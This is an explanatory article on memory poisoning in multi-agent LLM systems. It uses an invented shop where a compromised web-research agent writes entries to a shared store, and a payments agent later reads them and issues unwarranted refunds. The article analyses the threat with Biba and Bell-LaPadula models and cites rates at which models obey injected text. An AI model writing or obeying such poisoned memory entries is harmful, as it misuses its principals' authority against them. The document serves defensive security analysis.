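# How shared memory lets a compromised weak agent influence a privileged one in multi-agent AI systems

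## How agents with different permissions share memory

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it call tools. If the model's output names a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer, the program runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. A multi-agent system splits a job between several agents, usually with different tools. Many of these systems also give the agents a shared memory, such as a conversation log, a database or a folder of files, that all of them can read and write. This saves work, but it also connects agents whose permissions the builder meant to keep separate. An attacker who controls the least powerful agent can write something into the shared memory that the most powerful agent later reads and acts on, without either agent exceeding its tool permissions.

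### Context, tools and retrieval

The model keeps nothing between calls, so everything it works from has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window can hold the builder's instructions, the user's request, the contents of a web page and notes from last week, all with very different levels of authority. Chat formats mark where each passage came from, and models are trained to give weight to those marks, but nothing in the mechanism forces them to. This is why prompt injection works, where someone places text in an agent's input and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an agent asked only to summarise a web page might follow a line on that page as if it were a command.

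The program surrounding the model enforces tool permissions. It holds a list of tools and credentials for each agent and refuses any call that is not on the list. An agent without payment credentials cannot make payments, even if a web page has misled its model.

Memory joins the two. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the agent's loop as a pair of equations:

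$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t),\, g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $M_t$ is the memory and $R$ is the procedure that reads from it. The model $\pi_\theta$ turns the input, the retrieved notes and the current goals $g_t$ into an action $a_t$. Then $U$ updates the memory based on what happened, including feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. Du points out that even with one agent, a single bad write can corrupt the memory for many steps, because notes shape the decisions that shape later notes. If agents A and B share $M$, B's $R$ reads the memory that A's $U$ has changed, so an input that only reached A can alter what B does.

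In large stores the usual way to read is by similarity. An embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When an agent needs its notes, the program embeds the query $q$ in the same way, scores each entry $m$ by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|},$$

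and copies the few highest-scoring entries into the context. The score depends on the text of the entry and on nothing else about it. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a proposal for tracking where shared entries come from, spells out how much that leaves aside. It defines an entry as a record with seven parts: an identifier, the content, the agent that owns it, its visibility, references to the sources and earlier entries behind it, an optional trust label and other metadata. Similarity uses only the content. A store that ranks on content alone may therefore return an entry that is squarely on topic and still has no business influencing the action at hand. Two of the neglected items need names. The scope of an entry is the set of agents allowed to read it, and its provenance is the record of who wrote it and what they derived it from.

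### An example system

An online shop might run three agents. The research agent reads the public web and keeps notes on suppliers, product recalls and delivery problems, and can do nothing else. The support agent answers customers and can look up their orders. The payments agent issues refunds and pays suppliers' invoices. All three share one memory store, so if the research agent saves a recall notice on Monday, the support agent can read it when a customer complains on Tuesday, and the payments agent can read it when handling the refund.

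| Agent | Outside content it takes in | Tools it may call | Common store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Any public web page | Web search, page download | Read and write |
| Support agent | Customers' messages | Order look-up, replies to customers | Read and write |
| Payments agent | None directly; requests come from the shop's own systems | Refunds, supplier payments | Read and write |

The agents have very different tools but the same entry in the last column. The shop is invented, but its layout is plausible. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes fleets of agents in which a support agent's change to a customer's billing record affects a planning agent's schedule and a compliance system's audit trail.

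The research agent is the weak agent here. Its own tools can do little harm, and it mostly reads text written by strangers. The payments agent is privileged because its tools can take consequential actions. An agent is compromised when an attacker decides what it writes or does, whether through injected text, a malicious configuration or stolen access. A compromised research agent still cannot issue a refund, but it can write an entry to shared memory. If that entry is harmful and shapes later behaviour, the attacker has carried out memory poisoning.

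### What sharing buys

Memory clearly helps agents complete tasks. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spanning several sessions, replacing an agent that manages its memory with one that only has a long context window cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. This result supports giving each agent a memory, but agents can have memories without sharing them.

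*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the consultancy Accenture, provides the most direct measurement of the benefits of sharing. Five simulated users put questions about 609 news articles to six specialist agents, each with sole access to one subject's articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, a common memory reduced look-ups by up to 61% compared with separate memories. At 75% overlap, the reduction was 59%. Average accuracy stayed above 0.90 with sharing and was slightly lower without it. The isolated users therefore lost mostly time and money. How much they lost depended on the overlap, which the experimenters set, so a payments agent that asks questions nobody else asks would save far less by sharing.

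Some evidence suggests that shared memory also improves quality. *AIM* (2026), which proposes another shared-memory framework, cites work by Gao and Zhang in which a common memory pool improved question answering across agents. In *SciMARS* (2026), a multi-agent system for scientific discovery, agents work in roles and hand results to one another. The shared memory lets one role look up evidence that another recorded but the current handoff left out. By default, the system retrieves up to six records per role. Microsoft (2024) similarly argues for putting agents in a common chat, saying that a shared history preserves meaning best.

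Without access to the shared memory, the shop's payments agent would have to issue refunds without seeing the recall notice or ask the research agent again each time. If the research agent is compromised, a new answer from it is no safer than an old note. A builder who wants to avoid these repeated queries therefore has to decide which entries the agents share, and the available designs do this in quite different ways.

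### The designs in use

| Design | Who writes and reads | How an entry reaches the reader's context | How long it lasts | Who has access by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Every participant does both | The framework sends each message to every participant | The run, unless the builder saves the log | Everyone in the chat |
| State object | Each step reads and changes it | The program passes it to the next step | One thread, as long as its checkpoints exist | Every step in the graph |
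| Blackboard | Members of the board do both | The agent calls a tool that reads the board | As long as the board | Members of that board |
| Pooled vector database | Any connected agent does both | A similarity search copies in the best matches | Until someone deletes it | Any agent with a connection |
| Shared files and settings | Any agent with file access | The agent opens the file, or the program loads it at the start | Until someone edits the file | Whatever the operating-system account allows |
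| Memory service with scopes | Agents with a credential | A search returns matches that pass the scope check | Until a newer entry replaces it or someone deletes it | Agents within the entry's scope |

The simplest way for agents to share memory is through a shared conversation. AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for multi-agent systems, calls this group chat. In Microsoft's *Group Chat*, a worked example with a writer, an illustrator and an editor, every agent publishes to one thread and receives every message in it. A manager picks the next speaker, by rotation or by asking a model, but does not choose who receives the messages. When the writer finishes a draft, the code wraps the text as a user message, with a field naming the writer as its source, and sends it to the other agents. This matters for security because the editor's model receives the writer's output in the same type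 of message as a person's request. The manager's stopping rule, by contrast, is ordinary code that checks the source field, so an approval ends the chat only if it came from the editor.

AG2's *GroupChat* documents the same pattern in a separately maintained descendant of AutoGen, where the manager passes each message to all the other agents and they share one context. AG2's *Group chat* lists the package behind it, AG2 Classic, as in maintenance mode and directs users to version 1.0 or later. In AutoGen 0.4, Microsoft split group chat into ready-made team types, one with a fixed speaking order and one that selects the speaker, but both still send every message to all agents. If the shop's three agents shared such a chat, the payments agent would have every message from the research agent in its context, whether or not it had asked for them.

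LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, represents a system as a graph of steps, or nodes, that pass a state object between them. A node may be an agent, a plain function or another graph. LangChain's *Persistence* describes two ways to save what the nodes produce. A checkpointer saves a snapshot of the state at every step within one thread, meaning one conversation or job. The snapshots remain readable after the run ends. They accumulate until someone deletes them, unless the builder chose the in-memory version, which loses everything on a restart. A store, in LangGraph's narrower sense, holds data across threads, and LangChain recommends it for facts that must pass from one graph to another.

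According to LangChain's *Stores*, code in any node can write to this cross-thread store and search it. Each entry is filed under a namespace, a sequence of strings such as a customer's identifier followed by "memories". The code that makes the call supplies the namespace. Searches match by prefix, so a search under the customer's identifier alone returns everything filed below it. In LangChain's examples the namespace identifies the user, not the agent, so three agents that serve one customer would all use the same namespace. Any rule about which agent may use which namespace has to come from the node's code or from an authentication layer around the store. Each item has a value, key, namespace and two timestamps, but no standard field for the agent that wrote it, so developers who want to record the agent have to add it to the value. An entry reaches a model in one of two ways. In one of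 LangChain's examples, the node's code searches with the latest message as the query and adds up to three results to the prompt. Elsewhere, LangChain shows agents reading the store through a tool.

The blackboard is much older than language models and goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system that its designers described in 1980. Independent modules, called knowledge sources, monitored a central store for partial results they could extend and wrote their own hypotheses back to it, while a scheduler chose which module ran next. The idea spread to other problems that no single method could solve. In the mid-1980s, BB1 used a blackboard both to solve problems and to plan its own next steps, and a blackboard component later did planning for the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-1. In these systems, conventional code read entries in a machine-readable notation, so a wrong hypothesis could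 mislead a module but could not give it a new task.

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) revives the blackboard, now with free-text entries, as a testbed for studying the safety of language-model agents. The agents solve problems such as scheduling meetings, where each has private preferences and all share a measurable goal. They read and post by calling tools, and in the current implementation they can add to a board but not erase from it. A configuration graph determines which agents belong to which of several boards. Nakamura and colleagues justify this division by efficiency, since a single board for everybody would fill each agent's context with irrelevant conversation and lower its performance. The division also limits how far a bad entry can spread, which is useful because they go on to run attacks in the testbed.

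Vector-indexed memory has been described as a modern form of the blackboard. A pooled vector database is roughly a blackboard too large to read, so agents search it instead. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, treats a pool queried by similarity as the common form of shared memory. In Gao and Zhang's system, one of its examples, agents deposit pairs of prompts and answers, and a retriever finds the relevant pairs for the next agent that queries the pool. Rezazadeh and colleagues object that this scheme overlooks users' privacy and access constraints. They add that most multi-agent frameworks either keep no lasting memory or assume that everyone shares all of it.

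Newer research systems are slightly more varied. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) compares how ten memory systems decide who receives an entry. Seven fix the recipients in the design, two apply a policy, and one, the paper's own, learns to choose recipients for each entry. *Agentsensus* (2026), whose agents play characters in a simulated story world, can merge records from different agents. When an agent deposits a statement, the system searches the whole store for up to five close matches (cosine similarity of at least 0.70) and uses a language model to judge whether any of them means the same thing. If one does, the system merges the two records, lists both sets of owners and keeps the shorter text. Recall returns only records that the caller owns, but after a merge, a record an agent owns may contain another agent's words. Checking ownership when a record is read therefore gives less assurance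 than it appears to.

Coding agents often share plain files. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026) says that agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, coordinate through a common task list, where agents claim work, and a mailbox of free-text messages. Claude Code also has CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and an automatic memory. Xu's account is second-hand and his company ships a rival protocol, but these points are not the contentious ones. Settings files deserve more suspicion than ordinary notes because, when a program loads one at the start of every session, its text reaches the model whatever the task, without a search having to find it. File permissions attach to operating-system accounts, so agents that run under one account have the same rights over the file unless the builder separates them.

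In a memory service with scopes, each entry's scope specifies who can read it. MemClaw, the service that Margalit and colleagues describe, offers four scopes: visible to one agent, to a defined team, to everyone in a tenant (one customer organisation), or restricted by a special policy. For each write, the service records the agent, content, scope, time and provenance. For each read, it runs a similarity search, removes entries that the policy forbids or that newer entries have replaced, attaches the provenance and ranks the rest. When a credential belongs to a single agent, the service identifies the caller from the credential and discards any identity the caller claims.

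All of this assumes that every way of reading memory applies the scope. Margalit and colleagues found and reported such a gap in MemClaw, which has since been repaired. According to *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation for a memory product from the database company Neo4j, some reads do not filter by user identifier, and one message search accepts a session identifier without applying it. Neo4j tells builders to separate users at the workspace or database level and to check authorisation before calling the memory.

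Even if the memory service enforced scopes perfectly, the shop's research agent could still influence its payments agent. If the owner puts all three agents in one team, the research agent's entry is within scope for the payments agent, and the service correctly delivers it. Margalit and colleagues define leakage with a different danger in mind, that of a support agent reading notes meant for finance.

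### Collaborative Memory: a design that limits access

Rezazadeh and colleagues designed their system for permissions that differ between users and agents and change over time. It keeps two graphs. One links each user $u$ to the agents that user may call at time $t$, $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$, and the other links each agent $a$ to the resources it may open at that time, $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$, such as tools, interfaces and databases. Each memory entry $m$ has a permanent record of when it was created, which user contributed it, which agents took part, $\mathcal{A}(m)$, and which resources they opened while producing it, $\mathcal{R}(m)$.

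Each memory entry is stored in either a user's private tier or a tier shared between users. Agent $a$, working for user $u$, can read entry $m$ at time $t$ only if $u$ may call every agent that helped produce it, $\mathcal{A}(m)\subseteq\mathcal{A}(u,t)$, and $a$ may open every resource used to produce it, $\mathcal{R}(m)\subseteq\mathcal{R}(a,t)$. The system checks both conditions at each read, so withdrawing a permission also blocks access to older entries that depend on it. Similarity search then picks a few of the permitted entries from each tier.

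A write policy may then remove names, redact passages or block an entry from being stored, and a read policy may filter or rephrase what is retrieved. In the experiments, GPT-4o rewrote entries before they were stored, and the system later returned the stored text word for word.

In the shop, the rule keeps entries that the research agent derives from web pages away from the payments agent. Such an entry has the web in $\mathcal{R}(m)$, and the payments agent has no web access, so the condition on resources fails. But if the owner lets the payments agent browse, perhaps to check suppliers' sites, the entry passes, provided that the user may call the research agent. An entry that an agent writes without opening any resource always meets the condition on resources, because its $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. The rule protects secrets by ensuring that no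 reader learns what it could not have looked up itself. Each further resource that an agent may open therefore widens what it can read, and the agent with the most access takes in the most text from others. Neither condition tests the integrity of that text, meaning whether it should be believed.

The published tests fit this reading. In one, four simulated business roles sent 200 synthetic queries to four agents with unequal access, and partial sharing reduced the number of resource calls. In another, the experimenters granted and revoked permissions during the test, and users reached only the agents and resources that the graphs allowed at the time. None of the scenarios included an attacker. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a framework relying on language models can occasionally violate its own policies. *AIM* partly addresses this by putting the access check in the retrieval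 index, so that a search by anyone but its owner cannot return a private entry.

### The threat model

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, lists memory poisoning as one of nine risk categories and cites shared vector databases as a route for it. Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web-application risks, came first with 65.3% coverage, but they also state that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both can be true if the scale ran from 1 to 3, as their averages suggest. A framework that ignored every threat would then still score 33%, and 65.3% would be just under halfway between no coverage and full coverage. The threat list deserves some caution because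 a language model proposed the first 1,700 or so candidates and a single certified professional did the initial review.

The attacker who matters for influence through shared memory controls the weak agent's inputs or outputs and nothing else. In the shop, this person can publish a web page that the research agent reads, or has taken over the research agent and chooses what it writes. They have no credentials for the payments agent and send it no messages. They cannot edit its instructions, change any model's weights or alter the database, except by adding entries that the research agent is allowed to add. The attack succeeds when the payments agent uses its own valid permissions to do something the attacker wants and the shop's owner does not.

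Controlling an agent's inputs gives an attacker much less power than controlling its outputs. An attacker who controls only a web page needs the research agent to find the page, take something harmful from it and store that as an entry, and each step can fail. An attacker who controls the agent's output skips these steps. In both cases, the store must still return the entry at the right moment, and the payments agent's model must still act on it. An experiment that lets the attacker write entries directly therefore tests only these later steps, and its success rate overstates how often an attacker with only a web page would succeed.

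## Why permissions on tools do not contain influence through memory

The access table for the example shop gives the research agent web search and page download, neither of which can move money. The table correctly lists what each agent can do itself, but it omits what an agent can lead the others to do. To find that, the builder needs to trace where text can travel.

### Following text through the store

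Draw a point for every agent and every store. Add an arrow from each agent to the stores it can write to, and from each store to the agents that can read it. Where agents can message each other directly, add an arrow from sender to recipient. An agent's possible influence is every agent at the end of some chain of arrows that starts from it. If $a \to^{*} b$ means that such a chain leads from $a$ to $b$, and $T(b)$ is the set of tools that $b$ may call, then

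$$I(a)=\{\,b : a \to^{*} b\,\},\qquad T^{*}(a)=\bigcup_{b\in I(a)} T(b).$$

$I(a)$ is the set of agents that $a$ may influence, including itself, and $T^{*}(a)$ is the set of all tools those agents hold. In the shop, each of the three agents has one arrow to the single store and one arrow from it. A path therefore runs from the research agent through the store to the payments agent, so the research agent's $T^{*}$ includes refunds and supplier payments.

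| Agent | Tools it may call | Further tools it may influence through the store |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Web search, page download | Order look-up, replies to customers, refunds, supplier payments |
| Support agent | Order look-up, replies to customers | Web search, page download, refunds, supplier payments |
| Payments agent | Refunds, supplier payments | Web search, page download, order look-up, replies to customers |

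Every row now adds up to the same six tools. The number of routes by which one agent can influence another also grows faster than the number of permissions. If $n$ agents share one store, the builder grants each agent one permission to read and one to write. These $2n$ permissions create $n(n-1)$ routes, so ten agents have 20 permissions and 90 routes.

Splitting the store adds steps at which an attack can fail, but it does not rule the attack out. Suppose the research and support agents share one store, while the support and payments agents share another. A harmful entry from the research agent can still influence the payments agent if the support agent reads it and writes something harmful to the second store.

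Measures based on credentials do not capture influence through memory. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, counted how many tool actions a compromised sub-agent could take in 2,000 randomised scenarios, each with 8,100 possible actions. With a broad credential passed down unchanged, the sub-agent could take all 8,100. With their authorisation broker, which issues narrower credentials and checks each call, the mean was 1.5. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. The reduction is still useful, because a compromised research agent that held a payments credential could make payments directly, without influencing another agent through memory. But the count does not include anything that other agents do after reading the compromised agent's notes.

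*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, therefore separates the graph of who delegated authority to whom from the graph of where content, including memory entries, came from and where it can flow. A decision about a tool call needs both, because the first determines what authority is available and the second determines whether the content behind the call should be allowed to use it. The shop's access table covers only the delegation graph.

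Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents along with complete mediation, a principle from the same year that requires a check on every access. The shop follows this advice, and its three permission checks all correctly pass. The store checks that the research agent may write and that the payments agent may read, and the surrounding program checks that the payments agent may issue refunds.

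*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that complete mediation requires a decision on each call based on its actual values, such as the account that will receive the money. This would stop a payment to an account the shop has never approved. But it could still allow a refund of an ordinary amount to a real customer who is owed nothing, because every value in the call is acceptable and only the reason for making it is false.

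### Biba's integrity rules

Computer security has had a theory of this problem since the 1970s. As Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a university lecture, recounts, Ken Biba proposed three integrity policies in 1977, and one of them, strict integrity, had most of the later influence. It gives every subject $s$ (here, an agent) and every object $o$ (here, a store or an entry) an integrity level $i$, a rank for how far anyone may trust it not to have been tampered with. Two rules follow:

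$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } i(s)\le i(o), \qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } i(o)\le i(s).$$

An agent may not read from a lower level or write to a higher one. Together these rules prevent information from moving to a higher level along a path of any length, even though the system checks only single reads and writes. Let $i(x)$ be the level of $x$, and suppose information passes along a chain in which agent $s_k$ reads object $o_k$ and then writes object $o_{k+1}$. The write rule gives $i(o_{k+1})\le i(s_k)$ and the read rule gives $i(s_k)\le i(o_k)$, so $i(o_{k+1})\le i(o_k)$ at every step. After $n$ steps, the last object's level is therefore no higher than the first's.

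In the shop, give the research and support agents level 1, since both read text written by strangers, and the payments agent level 2. What level $\ell$ should the store have? It must be at least as high as every reader and no higher than any writer:

$$\max_{r\,\in\,\text{readers}} i(r)\;\le\;\ell\;\le\;\min_{w\,\in\,\text{writers}} i(w).$$

With all three agents reading and writing, that requires $2\le\ell\le1$, which is impossible. If the store has level 1, the payments agent breaks the read rule, and if it has level 2, the other two break the write rule. A store that every agent can read and write satisfies Biba's rules only if all the agents have the same level. Labelling each entry separately lets agents with different levels share a store within the rules, but the research agent's recall notice then has level 1, so the payments agent may not read it.

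Biba's ring policy is closer to what the shop does. It fixes every subject's integrity level, restricts writing and lets any subject read anything. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the policy assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly and produce output of a known integrity level. A conventional payments program that compares an invoice number with a table might meet that standard, but a language model open to prompt injection does not. *Biba's Other Policies*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes strict integrity as placing very little trust in subjects, which suits an agent whose model an attacker may have misled.

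### Why secrecy rules give the privileged agent the most to read

Many access rules exist to stop leaks, and their conditions for reading and writing are the reverse of Biba's. The standard example is the Bell-LaPadula model, developed for military secrets. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, explains that systems of this kind let someone read data only if their level is at least as high as the data's classification. A companion rule stops them from writing secrets to a lower level. If $c$ is the level of secrecy, a subject $s$ can read an object $o$ only if $c(s)\ge c(o)$ and write to it only if $c(o)\ge c(s)$.

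The payments agent handles bank details, so a secrecy rule would give it the highest clearance and let it read everything. The research agent would have the lowest clearance and could write upwards to any store. The rule therefore permits information to flow from the research agent to the payments agent, and prevents the flow of bank details in the opposite direction. *Collaborative Memory* has the same weakness.

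The two sets of rules need separate labels. If they shared a single ranking, reading would require $s$ to be both at least as high as $o$ and no higher than $o$, so agents could share only with agents of the same rank. A recall notice copied from the web is public and unreliable, whereas the shop's list of approved supplier accounts is confidential and has to be right.

### Three ways to keep the rules

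The simplest fix is to forbid the payments agent from reading the research agent's entries, as strict integrity does. Influence through memory then stops at the store, but the shop has to get recall notices to the payments agent by another route.

The second repair allows the read and lowers the reader afterwards. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, an agent that reads an object drops to the lower of the two levels:

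$$i'(s)=\min\big(i(s),\,i(o)\big).$$

*Adaptive Evaluation* concludes that an agent whose integrity level has been lowered may not authorise a high-integrity action. When the payments agent reads the notice about a recalled kettle, it drops from level 2 to level 1 and can no longer issue the refund for which it needed the notice. Biba recognised that a program could lose access it needed in this way and regain it only by restarting. A language-model agent is easy to restart because the surrounding program can clear its context. But any notes the agent saved after its level dropped must carry the lower level too. Otherwise the next session will treat them as trustworthy, and the restart will not have removed the influence of what the agent read.

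*ClawMMU* (2026), a proposed memory system for agents, gives any derived entry the lowest authority among its inputs. Under this rule authority levels only go down, so over time entries tend to collect at the lowest level. The system also addresses a problem that agents add to the older designs, which is that restoring a saved checkpoint can bring back old state, including entries whose authority someone has since revoked.

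*AgentKernel* (2026), another design, describes a similar result within one session when secrecy labels are also used. Combining the labels of everything an agent has read marks the whole session as both untrusted and secret, which makes most of the memory unusable. *AgentKernel* therefore labels individual entries, which keeps the memory usable. But once a trusted and an untrusted entry are in the same context, the labels alone do not show which one led to a tool call.

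The third repair is endorsement, in which a trusted party checks the entry and raises its integrity level. In *ClawMMU*, only the owner can do this. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties to agree. This rule comes from the Clark–Wilson integrity model, where separation of duties prevents anyone from completing a sensitive change alone. The paper also requires that an attacker who controls only low-integrity data be unable to trigger endorsement.

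In the shop, a member of staff could check the recall notice against the manufacturer's announcement and approve it. Approval from both the research agent and the support agent would add little assurance if they had read the same web page. A language model that must read the entry to judge it is a poor endorser because it is exposed to the same text as the payments agent. Endorsement preserves useful entries, but someone has to review each one, which is manageable for recall notices but impractical for thousands of routine notes.

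### A confused deputy that nobody asked

Security researchers often describe a misled agent as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts a lightly altered incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

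Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, when it could not state which it was using for a given write. He does not blame the compiler's code or a missing check on file names. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not provide it.

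The payments agent, like the compiler, holds authority that the attacker lacks. At Tymshare, the user ran the compiler and named the file, so the system could have checked whose authority applied to that request. But the research agent never calls the payments agent, so there is no call to authorise. It saves a note, which it is permitted to do, and the payments agent finds the note later while doing a job that the shop's own systems gave it.

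This matters because many safeguards attach to calls. Biba's own policy includes a third rule, under which a subject may not invoke one at a higher level, and it would block a request from the research agent to the payments agent. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses a more flexible rule, in which a chain of calls $\pi=(v_0,\dots,v_k)$ has only the tools that every member of the chain holds:

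$$T(\pi)=\bigcap_{j=0}^{k}T_{v_j}.$$

The research agent can search the web and download pages, while the payments agent can make refunds and pay suppliers. If the research agent called the payments agent, the rule would block any refund because the two agents have no permissions in common. When the influence passes through memory, the research agent is not in the call chain, which starts with the shop's own system and ends with the payments agent. Both are allowed to make refunds, so the rule approves the action.

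Definitions can miss the case in the same way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent accesses a resource it has permission for at the request of an authenticated user who does not. In the shop, the authenticated requester is the shop's own system, which has permission, so the definition does not apply.

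Siu and colleagues have another condition that should catch the attack. It requires identifying which inputs, including memory records, acted as instructions and tracing each to its source. A violation occurs if the source is unauthenticated and the action does not serve the user's objective. They present the functions that would do this as ideals, without claiming that anyone can build them perfectly. The check would also miss the attack if the store recorded only that the research agent wrote the entry, because the trace would end at an authenticated part of the system instead of the web page behind the entry.

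The paper's formal condition also conflicts with one of its own examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment method to use. The paper calls this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. Under the formula, however, any action that serves the task is secure, including this purchase. A memory entry that changes only one detail of a legitimate payment would likewise be a violation according to the text but secure according to the formula.

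Capabilities would solve part of the shop's problem. If the shop's system gave the payments agent a capability to pay one particular supplier account, a memory entry naming a different account would not give the agent authority to pay it. But some decisions involve more than choosing which account to pay. Whether a customer is owed a refund depends on facts that the payments agent may look up in shared memory.

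### A formal model that has reads but no writes

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) presents a formal model that covers multi-agent systems. It lists every kind of event that can occur, so readers can check whether influence through a shared store is among them.

| Event in the model | Notation | Part in the shop's memory path |
|---|---|---|
| A user sends an agent a query | $(u,q,a)$ | Starts the payments agent's task |
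| A tool returns a result to an agent | $(t,a,res)$ | Brings the web page to the research agent |
| A database returns content to an agent | $(d,a,ret)$ | Brings the entry to the payments agent |
| An agent calls a tool | $(a,t,args)$ | Issues the refund |
| An agent sends another a message | $(a_1,a_2,msg)$ | None |

The third event records the payments agent's read, but no event records an agent writing to a database. A call to a "save note" tool could represent the research agent's write, but nothing in the model connects that tool to the database the payments agent reads from.

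Ji and colleagues derive their five attack vectors from the events, so their list of attacks has the same omission. One vector is harmful text in a retrieval database, which they assume an outsider planted in advance. Another is a direct message between agents, as when a search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open a door. An entry that one agent writes and another retrieves has features of both but no vector of its own. Their definition of privilege escalation would still count the harmful refund, since it includes any tool call or argument beyond the minimum that the user's query requires.

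SEAgent, their defence, builds a graph of information flows with the same kinds of arrow, including one from a database to an agent but none from an agent to a database. It clears the graph after each round of work. To carry information between rounds, it keeps a separate dictionary of past material for each agent and marks each item's origin as a user, a tool or a database, but not an agent. This fits their design, in which agents do not share a memory. Adding a shared store would remove that separation, which their argument that memory introduces no new avenue of attack assumes.

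The model looks fairly easy to extend. A sixth event, $(a,d,entry)$, would record the write and add the missing arrow to the graph. SEAgent's existing rule against chains from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool would then match the full path. The graph would also have to persist between rounds, since the payments agent may read an entry a day after the research agent writes it. Marking the entire store as untrusted would avoid both changes, but the payments agent's own notes would then be untrusted too.

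### How a small chance adds up

A path on a graph has no probability attached. The following numbers are invented, to show how the steps combine. Suppose the research agent stores the harmful entry with probability 0.8. For each later task, a search returns the entry to the payments agent with probability 0.3, and having read it, the payments agent does what the attacker wants with probability 0.25. The chance that the attack succeeds in a single task is

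$$0.8\times0.3\times0.25=0.06,$$

or 6%. Over 20 tasks, the entry has to enter the store only once and then has 20 opportunities. If those opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$0.8\times\left[1-(1-0.3\times0.25)^{20}\right]\approx0.63.$$

The probability of success can never exceed 80%, the chance that the first step succeeds, however many tasks follow. Calculating it for 20 tasks as $1-0.94^{20}\approx0.71$ is wrong because that assumes the entry is stored again for every task. An attacker who controls the research agent's output can skip the uncertain first step, which raises the probability to 7.5% for one task and 79% for 20.

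The 20 opportunities are probably not independent. The payments agent runs the same model on the same entry each time, so if the model resists the entry on Monday, it may well resist it on Friday. Retrieval also depends on the wording of the task, and a shop's refund tasks resemble one another.

| Assumption about the 20 tasks | At least one success |
|---|---|
| Retrieval and compliance both vary independently | 63% |
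| Search returns the entry every time or never; compliance varies | 24% |
| The model obeys the entry every time or never; retrieval varies | 20% |
| Both are the same every time | 6% |

Each row has the same 6% chance for a single task, so the 63% comes largely from assuming that the tasks are independent. The expected number of harmful actions is $20\times0.06=1.2$ in every row. When successes cluster, harm is less likely to occur at all, but greater when it does. An owner who wants to avoid any harmful payment should therefore care a good deal about independence. An owner who is adding up expected losses can ignore it, provided that nobody notices the entry and removes it after the first loss.

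The invented probabilities can also change over time. If the payments agent writes its own note after reading the harmful entry, a later search is more likely to retrieve harmful content because there are two entries to find instead of one. Du describes this kind of lasting corruption from a single bad write. A correction or an expiry date makes retrieval less likely.

Compliance is the least certain of the three numbers. Mellafe Zuvic reports how often models attempted an unauthorised call after reading injected text that presented the call as part of the user's task. The rate was 0.000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 1.000 for GPT-4o mini. Framing also affected the rate, which for GLM-4.7 rose from 0.283 with a crude instruction to 1.000 with one fitted to the task. Such large differences between models suggest that the clustered rows of the table apply, because a shop normally runs one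 model for many tasks.

The channel through which text reaches an agent may also matter. When Ji and colleagues tested an undefended agent on attacks meant to cause financial harm, about 7% succeeded when the text arrived as a tool result and about 50% when it arrived as retrieved content. Neither study required one agent to write the text and another to find it later, so the figures apply only to the last of the calculation's three steps.

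### The objection that reachability is only an upper bound

An arrow in the graph shows only that text can reach a model, which may read it and carry on as before. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, finds limited direct evidence on when influence from other agents or shared state lastingly redirects an agent's goals, as opposed to changing its behaviour for a while.

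The graph also overstates influence in other ways. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), which defines nearly the same relation between agents, calls it a "conservative screening condition", because successive arrows may involve different resources and a path can exist without any single piece of information travelling its full length. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) adds that ordinary reachability cannot distinguish one sufficient cause from several that must occur together. For example, the graph has the same arrow from the store to the payments agent whether the shop pays a refund on the basis of a note alone or also requires a member of staff to approve it.

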